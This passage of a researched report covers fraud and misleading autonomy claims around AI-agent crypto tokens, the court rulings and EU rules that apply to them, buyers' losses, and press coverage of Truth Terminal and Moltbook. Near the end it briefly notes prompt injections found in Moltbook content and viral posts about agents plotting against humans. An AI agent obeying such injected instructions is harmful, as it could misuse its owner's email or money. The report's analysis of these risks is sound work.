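Plaintiffs also have to connect their losses to the deception. Agent tokens as a group crashed in 2025, so a buyer who lost 95% might have lost nearly as much if every statement about the product had been true. A better measure is how much extra the buyer paid because of the false claim. If the truth came out on a particular date and moved the price, an expert could estimate this amount with an event study around that date.

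### False AI claims by ordinary companies

Courts have said little so far about false claims by sellers of agent tokens. The closest precedents involve ordinary companies, where nobody had to argue about whether a coin was a security. *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues, 2025) finds that agencies have used existing fraud laws for these cases instead of new rules about AI.

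In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia had said that it fed clients' spending and social media data into an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC said Delphia had not done this, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty. The other firm called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and promised AI-driven forecasts that the SEC said it didn't use. Sellers of agent tokens make similar claims, but an important difference is that the SEC can inspect an investment adviser's records.

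The case against the chief executive of Nate, a shopping app, is even closer to the allegations that hidden humans were behind an agent. Prosecutors charged Alberto Saniger with fraud in April 2025. They allege that he told investors AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases, when the real figure was close to zero and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did the work.

Prosecutors accuse Ilit Raz, the founder of a recruitment company called Joonko, of inventing customers and revenue, not of faking the company's AI product. A token seller with a working agent could commit similar fraud, for example by faking partnerships. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Raz had not yet appeared in court to answer the charges, and those against Saniger were still unproven.

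The FTC has brought similar cases to protect consumers. It accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The same approach would fit a seller of an agent token who claims the agent beats human traders but has never compared them.

#### What "fully autonomous" means

Private suits by shareholders have produced the most detailed rulings on wording. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) covers nine decisions on motions to dismiss, in which a judge asks whether the complaint would state a valid claim if its facts were true. The judges threw out at least part of every case. These are some of the statements they considered:

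| Claim | Company | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The human out of the loop" | Cruise, owned by General Motors | Case could proceed | Investors could take it to mean no human input at all, and people were involved |
| "Fully driverless" and "fully autonomous" | Cruise | Dismissed | The company had made clear that it meant no safety driver in the car, and had disclosed its remote operators |
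| "Safer than a human driver" | Cruise | Dismissed | The complaint didn't compare the cars with human drivers |
| Journeys without human intervention | Tesla | Dismissed | The complaint had no specific facts showing that the cars couldn't do this at the time |
| "Complex AI software" | GigaCloud | Case could proceed | Employees said the company relied on manual calculations |

The two Cruise rulings on autonomy show that a court won't necessarily use a dictionary definition. The company had repeatedly explained what it meant by "fully autonomous", even though the phrase sounds absolute. ai16z disclosed its agent's limits mainly in notes and audio sessions, while its fund page said "fully managed". A judge could reasonably treat ai16z's claim as closer to "the human out of the loop".

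Courts treat vague slogans as sales talk, and they protect predictions more than descriptions of the present. In a case against the electronics company Vicor, the judge dismissed claims over statements about an expected AI-related deal because the company had expressed expectations, not certainty. Zerebro's founders would have a similar defence for products they said were coming, but not for a product they said already worked.

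Plaintiffs in the GigaCloud case had employees as witnesses, but buyers of agent tokens usually have only wallet records. Without a former developer or leaked messages, they may struggle to survive a motion to dismiss on the autonomy claim itself, even in a court that takes the wording seriously.

### The European Union's white paper rules

The EU has avoided much of the argument about Howey by regulating most tokens as a separate category. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to ordinary tokens since 30 December 2024. Anyone who offers a token to the public or seeks to list it on a trading platform generally has to publish a white paper describing the project, the people behind it, the technology and the risks. National authorities receive the paper but don't approve it in advance, so a token can be offered without an official check that its AI exists.

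Holders can claim damages if the white paper was incomplete, unclear or misleading and they lost money as a result. The company and its managers can both be liable, and a disclaimer can't remove this liability. However, a holder has to provide evidence that the white paper influenced their decision to buy, sell or exchange the token. This requirement makes it harder to sue than under New York's consumer statutes, especially for someone who bought after reading one post on X. Marketing posts also have to be fair and consistent with the white paper, but this right to damages covers only the white paper. National law may provide other rights to damages.

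MiCA is poorly suited to launchpad coins. It generally exempts offers worth no more than €1 million over 12 months from the white paper requirement, and a Pump.fun coin graduates after taking in just 85 SOL, about $15,000 at the price when Zerebro launched. The exemption covers only the offer, so a later listing on a regulated platform can still require a white paper.

The regulation's introductory text says that tokens with no identifiable issuer should fall outside the white paper rules, although companies that provide services for such tokens remain covered. This exemption makes sense for Bitcoin, which has no company behind it, but it is less clear how it applies to a coin like GOAT. Someone created GOAT and could perhaps be identified from an exchange's records, so the coin might appear to have no identifiable issuer only because nobody has searched thoroughly enough.

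In practice, a European buyer of an anonymously issued coin has nobody to sue over a white paper unless a trading platform or another identifiable seller took responsibility for it. MiCA's bans on insider dealing and market manipulation may help if the coin trades on a regulated platform, but they are much less useful if it trades only in a decentralised pool.

### Which cases the authorities took

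Publicly known cases so far fall into a pattern:

| Kind of offer | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented AI trader or miner | Profit Connect, Cryptoaiml | SEC suits against both, and a prison sentence for Profit Connect's owner |
| Coin with allegedly faked endorsements | TruthGPT Coin | Action by state regulators |
| Fake trading volume for sale | CLS Global, Gotbit | Criminal convictions |
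| False AI claims to company investors | Nate, Joonko | Criminal charges |
| Agent token | ai16z, Zerebro | Private suits |
| Coin using a real AI company's name | Claud, BingChatGPT | Mostly warnings |

The authorities have preferred cases where they could prove deception without judging the quality of an AI system. Profit Connect's bank records showed no trading, so the authorities did not need to evaluate the supercomputer it claimed to use. In the NexFundAI investigation, market makers described their services to undercover agents on recorded calls. In the Nate case, prosecutors could count the purchases that people had completed by hand.

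Cases over agent tokens are harder to bring. Many of the tokens have some working software, so a case may depend on how much a person helped it on a particular day. The founders may also have disclosed the truth somewhere. Buyers' losses are spread over thousands of wallets in many countries, and the SEC has largely given up jurisdiction over coins without a business plan. A private lawyer who would share in a settlement has more reason to take these cases than a prosecutor who has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

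The lack of prosecutions doesn't show that the founders of agent tokens are innocent or that prosecutors have rejected these cases. Investigations are often secret and take time. A jury convicted Brent Kovar, for example, five years after the SEC sued Profit Connect. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring wire fraud charges, so they could charge someone until the end of 2029 over statements made in late 2024.

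### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that securities registration suits large companies with shareholders, accounts and offices but is a poor fit for three programmers whose token pays for a service. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has described the old approach as forcing a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”* (2026). He also criticised the SEC for making policy through lawsuits, which left honest developers to guess what was legal.

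If registration costs more than a small project can raise, its founders may move abroad, stay anonymous or avoid making specific promises. An affordable exemption could give buyers more information than a strict rule that few sellers follow. Fraud would still be illegal under the exemption, and regulators would have more time to pursue people who steal.

The case for stricter rules is that fraud law comes too late. The seller of an agent token knows who controls the wallets, what insiders paid and whether people approve the agent's trades, while buyers have to guess. After the token collapses, each buyer may have lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile, and the founder may have spent the money or, like Walters, say that he can't afford to fight. Requiring sellers to disclose these facts before the sale would help buyers who read the disclosure, and a false disclosure would be much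 easier to prosecute than a slogan.

Stricter registration wouldn't stop an anonymous person from launching a coin in two minutes. It would mostly affect founders who use their real names, who are often the better ones. Requiring a short disclosure from named founders and promoters is more promising than full registration. They would state how many tokens they and their associates hold, which wallets they use, and what work people do behind the AI agent. Launchpads could display the answers next to the price and warn buyers when there are none.

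An honest founder could meet such a duty in an afternoon. The SEC's proposed exemptions could include it, but only for tokens sold with an investment contract. Under the current interpretation, a seller could still avoid the duty by making no specific promises and calling the token a meme coin.

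## What buyers lose

The case for stricter rules depends partly on how much money buyers lose, which is easy to misjudge badly. A $2 billion fall in a token's market capitalisation doesn't necessarily mean its holders lost $2 billion, because they may have paid less than that for their tokens.

### Paper value and actual losses

Suppose a liquidity pool holds 10,000 SOL and 200 million tokens, and one trader holds the remaining 170 million tokens. At the quoted price of 0.00005 SOL, the trader's tokens are worth 8,500 SOL. But selling them all at once would raise the pool's token reserve to 370 million, so its SOL reserve would have to fall to 5,405. The trader would receive about 4,595 SOL before fees, just over half of the quoted value.

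If the trader had originally bought all 170 million tokens from this pool, they would have cost 4,595 SOL by the same formula, so the trader would break even apart from fees. The purchase would have raised the market capitalisation from 5,405 SOL to 18,500 SOL. The sale would erase that increase of about 13,100 SOL, but nobody would lose that amount because nobody had paid it.

A realised loss is how much less a trader gets from selling tokens than he paid for them. An unrealised loss is the shortfall on tokens he still holds, usually valued at the latest price. Traders often can't sell at that price, so paper values can also make them look richer than they are. Gafarov simulated accounts that started with 1 SOL and copied successful teams of coin creators, chosen with hindsight. The account ended above 1 SOL on paper in all eight periods with a suitable team, but it had more than 1 SOL in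 cash in only five of them.

The money that traders pay for a token goes to other traders, goes to the platform as fees, or stays in the pool. One trader's loss is therefore mostly another's gain or the platform's fee, so traders' combined loss can be small even when many of them lose a lot. For example, if one person makes $1 million from a thousand others who lose $1,000 each, the combined loss of all 1,001 traders is zero.

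### Eleven agent tokens

The most useful count for AI-branded tokens comes from Yu and colleagues, who estimated the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets in eleven agent tokens on Solana. By the end of February 2026, the wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million, including unrealised gains and losses, and 62.2% of them had lost money. (A wallet counts once for each token it held.) The combined results for individual tokens follow from the averages in the paper:

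| Project | Wallets | Share that lost money | Median result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 66.6% | −$3.93 | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | 53.8% | −$0.01 | +$24 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 65.8% | −$0.19 | +$8 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 78.1% | −$29.69 | −$166 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 62% | $0 to −$21 | −$54 million |

The holders of ai16z lost about $4.5 million between them, although the token's market capitalisation had fallen by more than $2 billion.

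The losing wallets lost far more than the combined net loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% of winning wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, so the winners made about $2.2 billion in total and the losers must have lost about $2.4 billion. One ai16z wallet gained $158.2 million, while the typical wallet lost a few dollars or nothing.

All these figures are rough. The researchers inferred trades from daily balances, so they counted newly created tokens and airdrops as purchases at that day's price. Someone who received free tokens before a crash appears to have lost money, and a creator who got tokens for almost nothing appears to have paid the market price, which hides part of the creator's profit.

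A few wallets also greatly affect the total. The worst results in the table's four named projects add up to a loss of $273 million, more than the net loss of all 925,323 wallets. Some of these wallets may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for thousands of customers, or to the projects themselves. The count also leaves out the agent tokens on Virtuals, because the researchers couldn't tell which agent a holder of VIRTUAL was interested in.

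Buyers would have lost money in ordinary crypto too, but less. During the study period, SOL fell 54% from its peak to its low point, while the agent tokens fell 93% on average.

### Winners and losers on Pump.fun

Studies of launchpads cover many more traders but don't separate AI coins from the rest. Loke, writing for CoinGecko, found that most Pump.fun traders who sold their coins lost money in most months from April 2024 to late 2025. The share who made a profit rose from 30.1% in June 2025 to 73.3% in April 2026.

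According to Index.vn, the study counts only coins that people sold and doesn't remove bots or wash trading. It therefore doesn't show that three quarters of traders came out ahead. If someone buys ten coins for $10 each, sells one for $25 and can't sell the other nine because they are worthless, the study would record a $15 profit even though the trader is down $75.

The result also depends on whose data one uses. For March 2026, Loke found 70% of traders in profit. That month, Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* covered another analyst's figures, in which 50.6% had lost money over the past month and 45.6% had made up to $500. Together, these groups made up about 96% of traders, and a market commentator wrongly claimed that all of them had lost money.

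People who launch coins in bulk seem to do much better. An analyst cited by HODL FM estimated that the 250 most successful creator wallets took in about $79 million over six months from 194,000 tokens. That averaged about $316,000 per wallet and $400 per token. The analyst picked these wallets for their success, so they aren't typical of creators.

### Fraud reported to the FBI

Official statistics cover a different kind of loss, mostly from fake trading platforms like those in the Cryptoaiml case. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 61,559 complaints about crypto investment fraud in 2025 and reported losses of $7.228 billion, 25% more than in 2024. Many gave their age:

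| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 629 | $13 million | $20,000 |
| 20–29 | 4,627 | $117 million | $25,000 |
| 30–39 | 8,576 | $413 million | $48,000 |
| 40–49 | 10,750 | $925 million | $86,000 |
| 50–59 | 9,856 | $1,383 million | $140,000 |
| 60 and over | 13,685 | $2,764 million | $202,000 |

These averages are thousands of times larger than the median losses on agent tokens, partly because someone who lost $4 on a meme coin is unlikely to report it to the FBI. The schemes also work differently. A fake platform shows victims false profits so that they keep sending money, whereas a coin's buyer can see the price fall.

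The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. This total includes any complaint that mentions AI, such as those about cloned voices or chatbot-written messages, so it doesn't measure losses from AI-branded tokens. Even the losses involving both AI and crypto are uncertain, because one table lists them as $659 million and another as $742 million.

Many victims never report their losses, so the real total is probably higher than the reported one. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that crypto scams cost Americans $80.7 billion in 2025. This is about 7.1 times the $11.4 billion in crypto-related losses reported to the FBI. The group's totals for all online crime and for AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported figures,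 so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to all three. That makes the crypto figure very speculative, especially if people are more likely to report losing $200,000 than losing $200.

### "99% of it" are scams

The best-known figure for fraud among agent tokens, 99%, comes from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen crypto. *On-chain Detective ZachXBT Slams AI Agent Tokens, Calls 99% Scams* (Okoth, 2025) quotes his reply to a post asking why AI agents needed tokens at all. The article appeared on 6 January, the day the market value of agent tokens peaked.

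ZachXBT's warning was well timed, but the article gives no sample, method or definition of a scam, so the 99% is best read as a figure of speech. Researchers have measured several other things that people might confuse with it:

| Share | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 10,758 Pump.fun coins launched in one day in 2024 | Attracted too little money to graduate |
| 82.6% | 707 meme coins that had more than doubled | Showed at least one warning sign of manipulation |
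| 62.2% | Wallets in eleven agent tokens | Lost money |
| 29% | 275 AI tokens from April 2025 | No longer traded in September 2026 |

None of these figures is a rate of fraud. The graduation figure, from The Defiant, is closest to 99%, but a coin can fail to attract buyers without anyone being deceived. Mongardini and Mei counted warning signs only among coins with large gains. Shen and colleagues measured survival, and a coin can keep trading after losing nearly all its value. Of 59 prominent AI-agent projects that still had a priced token, 17 had tokens that had lost more than 90% of their value since April 2025, but a price drop doesn't establish fraud either.

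To estimate that rate, researchers would have to randomly sample agent tokens, record what each seller claimed, and find out which claims were knowingly false. The ICO research that estimated issuer fraud at 10.5% came closest to this.

In the same post, ZachXBT said AI coins were probably worse than earlier fads because "at least meme coins promise nothing", while AI coins are made to look legitimate to unsuspecting buyers. A false claim that a token's AI agent is autonomous can deceive buyers in a way that a silly mascot alone hardly can.

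### Who buys, and whether they are gambling

A wallet doesn't record its owner's age, income or knowledge of crypto, so blockchain studies can't show who the buyers are. The FBI's age figures describe people who reported fraud, and the buyers of joke coins may be much younger.

For their master's thesis, *Early Wallet Behavior and Transparency in Meme Coin Markets*, Baran, Kéri and Koturić (2025) analysed Reddit discussions of three meme coins, TRUMP, MELANIA and LIBRA, up to the end of February 2025. They concluded that hype, fear of missing out and a sense of belonging helped keep people investing after the best chance of profit had passed. None of the coins had an AI theme, and people who post on Reddit may differ from buyers who don't.

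Defenders of the trade can argue that buyers know they are gambling. The small median losses fit this view, since many people seem to have risked only small sums. Pump.fun also looks more like a casino than a stockbroker. Luo and colleagues describe how each trade moves a coin's name to the front page with a brief jiggle. The price of ai16z also kept rising after Protos's correction, which suggests that many buyers hadn't heard about it or didn't care.

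Other buyers seem to have believed the claims. GOAT's price plunged over a spelling mistake that seemed human, which would be unlikely if every buyer had only wanted to bet on a joke. The plaintiffs in the ai16z and Zerebro cases also complained about false product claims, although suing gave them an obvious reason to emphasise these.

Both groups can be victims of the same lie. Someone who buys an agent token only to resell it may still need a later buyer who believes the autonomy claim, and may not find one if the claim turns out to be false. People who bet on a coin's popularity also accept the risk of losing, but they haven't agreed to trade against secret wallets that belong to its founders.

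The gambling argument is much weaker for invented AI traders, whose customers think they are making an investment. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of crypto investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed.

### Harm beyond money

The FBI referred 38 of those 3,780 people, or 1%, to a specialist for suicide intervention. Several others were about to invest money they needed for serious medical treatment. One woman was planning to sell her house to invest another $500,000. These were victims of investment fraud in general, and the FBI doesn't report how many had fallen for an AI pitch. The figures also can't show how often people who lose money on agent tokens suffer similar harm.

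Victims are also targets for recovery scams, in which someone posing as a lawyer, an official or a recovery firm offers to get the lost money back. The FBI received 10,516 crypto-related complaints about such scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. Some of that sum may be money lost in the original fraud, so adding it to the $7.2 billion could count some losses twice.

### What victims get back

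The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, 58% of the amount at stake. A crypto buyer's chances are almost certainly much worse, because the team handled less than half a percent of all complaints and works mainly with banks, which can recall a transfer if the customer reports it quickly. A blockchain has no such procedure, although an exchange can freeze stolen crypto that reaches an account there. The FBI's warnings to victims also saved an estimated $226 million that year, mostly money people hadn't yet sent.

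Lawsuits can recover money only if the defendant still has some. ai16z's founder settled by handing over the project's remaining treasury and available funds. Yu and colleagues valued the fund's assets at $138,957 in November 2025. An equal split among the 3,945 wallets that had lost money, according to the complaint, would give each about $35. The actual amount may be quite different, because the treasury's value could have changed by August 2026 and the settlement included other funds.

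Buyers of an ordinary launchpad coin may have nobody to pursue even if they can trace every payment, because much of their money went to earlier buyers who sold at a good time and made no false claims.

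## What token promotion teaches the public about AI

Many more people read about AI-branded tokens than buy them. Readers who don't buy lose no money on a false claim about an AI agent, but they may come away with a wrong idea of what AI can do.

### From a token holder to a newspaper reader

Suppose the seller of an agent token falsely claims that the agent invests money without help. Holders repeat the claim because they profit if the price rises. The price does rise, and onlookers take this as a sign that the claim is true. Journalists then report the claim along with the price, though they can quickly check only the price. People with no interest in crypto read the story and remember that an AI made money.

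There is good evidence that holders do this kind of promotion. When GOAT appeared, The Defiant reported that traders who had just bought it coaxed the chatbot Truth Terminal into discussing it, to draw attention to their investment. According to CoinDesk (2024), traders promoted GOAT as the first "VC-backed, AI-endorsed token". The "VC-backed" part was false, because Marc Andreessen's grant predated the coin and he said he had no role in GOAT and owned none. Other people sent their own coins to the bot's wallet, which soon held more than 300 tokens. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, since anyone who looked it up would see the coins' names.

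It is less clear that a rising price makes people believe a claim. The best evidence shows beliefs affecting prices instead. When the bot's spelling mistake made traders suspect a human author, GOAT fell nearly 60% before partly recovering, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Andy Ayrey, the bot's creator, said that misunderstandings about language models could move the price "up and down really drastically".

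### The AI that became a millionaire

The press's part is easy to document in the case of Truth Terminal. On 15 October 2024 Arkham, a firm that tracks crypto wallets, published *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Its subtitle was "The First AI Millionaire", but in the text Arkham wrote only that the bot might be on track to become a millionaire, and that users had sent it the tokens.

Two days later, Coinspeaker published *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* (2024). According to the article, the bot had received a fake GOAT coin as a gift and exchanged it for $20,000 worth of the real one, so nobody had invested $20,000. The Donut (2024), a general-interest newsletter, reported instead that the bot bought the $20,000 of GOAT thanks to Andreessen's grant. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Becomes First AI Crypto Millionaire As GOAT Crosses $400M* went furthest, claiming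 that the bot turned $50,000 into $1 million through "strategic meme token investments" and that it "autonomously trades crypto".

Readers learn very different things about AI from these versions, because a bot that receives gifts is popular, while one that multiplies its money twentyfold in a few months seems to be an extraordinary investor.

International Business Times had reported in July that Ayrey filtered the posts, and after the spelling mistake in October he said that he controlled the wallet too. Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves a note about his role that somebody wrote that same week for X's fact-checking programme. Ayrey later told Agnew that the bot didn't clearly fit the way people talk about agents. He also described it in terms that don't suit a strategic investor, saying that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler".

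The press had some basis for its story, though. The model did write the words, and the wallet's contents did pass $1 million on paper. Ayrey had said that the bot might become the first AI millionaire, and his statement that it "writes all of its own tweets" was easy to misread as a claim that nobody else was involved.

The false version also kept circulating after the correction. On 22 October, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz published a podcast episode, *Truth Terminal*, whose description calls the bot autonomous and says it generates content "independently". A crypto encyclopedia's entry, also called *Truth Terminal*, says the bot manages its account "without human involvement". A reader who looked up the bot there would be more misled than one who had read only the article about the spelling mistake.

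### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reached a much wider audience. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and by 5 February DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) was describing it as going mainstream. The site works like the forum Reddit, except that agents are supposed to write the posts while people watch.

*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, ran under a headline about agents starting a religion and plotting to overthrow humans. Its first paragraph added that some people seemed to be hijacking the site and role-playing as AI. The version in Fortune (2026) also quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, who thought the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between. The article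 was therefore much better than its headline, which is all that many people see.

#### How much of it people wrote

Nobody knows how many of the posts on Moltbook came from people, because the site didn't check. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. A flaw also let outsiders post as any agent.

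Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were directing. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. To measure how irregularly an account posted, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.5.

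Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. These are percentages of accounts rather than posts, and they exclude the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

The method is ingenious, but the results are shaky. Software that crashes or replies to events also posts irregularly, and Li had no accounts whose true status was known. The main check was an outage in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the restart, as expected if people were operating them. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts then jumped to 47.9% over the first few days. Li's explanation for the jump, that those agents needed no human help to return, contradicts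 the explanation for the first six hours.

Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the threats against humanity, and found that none first appeared on an account with clearly regular timing. That makes the "robot uprising" much less impressive, although it doesn't prove that people wrote the posts. Li also treats the absurd humour of the religion's founding post as a sign of a human author. This is weak evidence, because two copies of Claude had already invented an absurd religion in Ayrey's experiment.

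Two smaller studies looked at the text instead of the timing. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* found mostly AI writing, but the few human posts attracted a disproportionate share of the conversation. *Humans on Moltbook* estimated that people had probably written two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. These results are compatible, since popular posts may not be typical. Neither study is strong evidence, because GPTZero sells AI-detection software and *Humans on Moltbook* relied mainly on a language model to classify the posts.

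#### Posts that claimed coins

Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* and found that 62.8% were commands to create, claim or register tokens rather than conversation. Typically, an account posted a line of code asking for 100 units of a token called CLAW. A program outside Moltbook read the post and credited the account, and the owner could later move the tokens to a blockchain. Outside developers, rather than Moltbook, introduced this system.

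On 9 February, the busiest day, 96% of the 371,221 posts were token commands. People who cited the number of posts as a measure of how much AI agents talked to each other were mostly counting requests for free coins, which a very simple script could send. Li's supposedly complete two-week collection contains only 226,938 posts, fewer than were made on that one day, so it must have large gaps.

Ayan says it is impossible to tell whether any particular account was autonomous. Even researchers don't always mention that uncertainty. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes its Moltbook data as agents interacting "with minimal direct human supervision". The paper also reports that weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold.

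#### The coin and the story

Moltbook's fame quickly led to speculation in crypto coins. CoinDesk (2026) reported on 30 January that the coin MOLT had risen more than 7,000%, and that none of the coins themed on Moltbook was officially connected to the site. However, Moltbook's X account had reportedly claimed the trading fees from another of these coins. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that MOLT peaked at $93 million and then crashed 75%.

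NDTV's *Moltbook Chaos Fuels 7,000% Surge In AI-Linked Memecoin* reported the price rise to a general audience alongside the doubtful claim that only AI bots could post on the site. Li gives the rise as 1,800%, but either percentage means little, because a new coin starts near zero and the rise depends on when one starts counting.

The coin probably did little to make Moltbook famous. Elon Musk called the site the "very early stages of the singularity", which would have made news without any coin, and token commands peaked after the first wave of headlines. Truth Terminal was different, because GOAT made it the millionaire that the press wrote about.

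### Who finds AI magical

Researchers would have to ask readers to learn whether such stories change what they believe. A related paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower.

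In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of it. The researchers think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. The results don't show that these people also believe exaggerated claims about AI.

People who knew less about AI were keener than those who knew more to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion, but less keen to use it for other tasks. If this carries over to tokens, a chatbot with a dirty sense of humour should appeal most to people who know little about AI, and a trading algorithm should appeal more to those who know a lot. This is a guess, since none of the seven studies involved tokens.

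Tully and colleagues suggest that companies aim their marketing at people who know less about AI and emphasise its magic. A teaching summary from the American Marketing Association (2025) includes a discussion question about whether this might lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

### Believing too much and too little

Someone who believed CoinGape's story in 2024 would have credited Truth Terminal with an ability it had never shown. People who learn that such a story was false can make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI agents are a fiction. That conclusion would be badly out of date in 2026, when agents shop and browse for their owners.

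The traders who sold GOAT over a spelling mistake made both errors within a few weeks. They first treated the bot's posts as the work of a machine acting alone, then decided from one misspelled word that a person had written them. Ordinary readers are unlikely to do better, since these traders had money at stake and therefore a strong reason to learn how language models work.

Dismissal can also hide real dangers. A reader who heard that the robot religion was a stunt might reasonably stop paying attention and never learn about them. The breach at Moltbook exposed about 1.5 million keys that controlled agents' accounts, and Li cites researchers who found that 2.6% of the site's content contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent obey a stranger. An agent with access to its owner's email could do serious damage by following one, whether a person or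 another agent wrote it.

The essay *Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses the argument that the agents were only role-playing. An agent that plays a programmer and produces working software has written software. Likewise, an agent that sends away its owner's money while playing a villain has still sent it. This reasoning applies only to what an agent actually does, so a post about overthrowing humanity counts only as a post.

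### How to measure the effect

Neither Tully and colleagues nor the Moltbook researchers measured what token promotion does to people's beliefs. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers would recruit people who have never owned crypto and randomly give each of them one of four versions of a news story about an invented AI agent:

| | No token in the story | A token that rose 7,000% |
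|---|---|---|
| The agent "acts on its own" | Version A | Version B |
| The same, plus the creator's statement that he approves its actions | Version C | Version D |

Afterwards, all readers would say whether they think the agent acts without human help. If more of them think so after reading B than after reading A, they are treating the price as evidence. Comparing B with D would show how much a plain statement from the creator helps. With about 400 readers per version, the researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 60%.

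The participants should also predict which tasks on a list of real ones current agents can do. The list should include tasks that agents can do and tasks that they can't, which would reveal both overestimates and underestimates. To test whether people become dismissive of real research, the researchers could tell half of the participants that the story was false and the token had collapsed, then ask everyone how seriously they take a genuine study of risky behaviour by AI agents. If those who were told take the study less seriously, exposing a false claim has damaged trust in real research.

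Such an experiment would still measure the effect of one article on one day, not that of months of posts from people who own the coin. It also wouldn't show how many people see these stories.

### A small share of what people hear

Token promotion is surely a small part of what most people hear about AI. They also use chatbots, talk to colleagues and read about jobs, schools and new models, so even a very misleading story about a meme coin is unlikely to change the average person's view of AI much.

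Token promotion may have more influence on subjects where people have few other sources of information. In October 2024 hardly anyone had used an AI agent, so some readers may have first heard of agents through a bot that supposedly got rich by itself. That problem should shrink as more people try agents and see what they do well and badly. Personal experience helps less with claims that people can't test themselves, such as what thousands of agents do when left alone together. The claims about Moltbook were of this kind, and most of the confusion about it would have arisen even without a coin.
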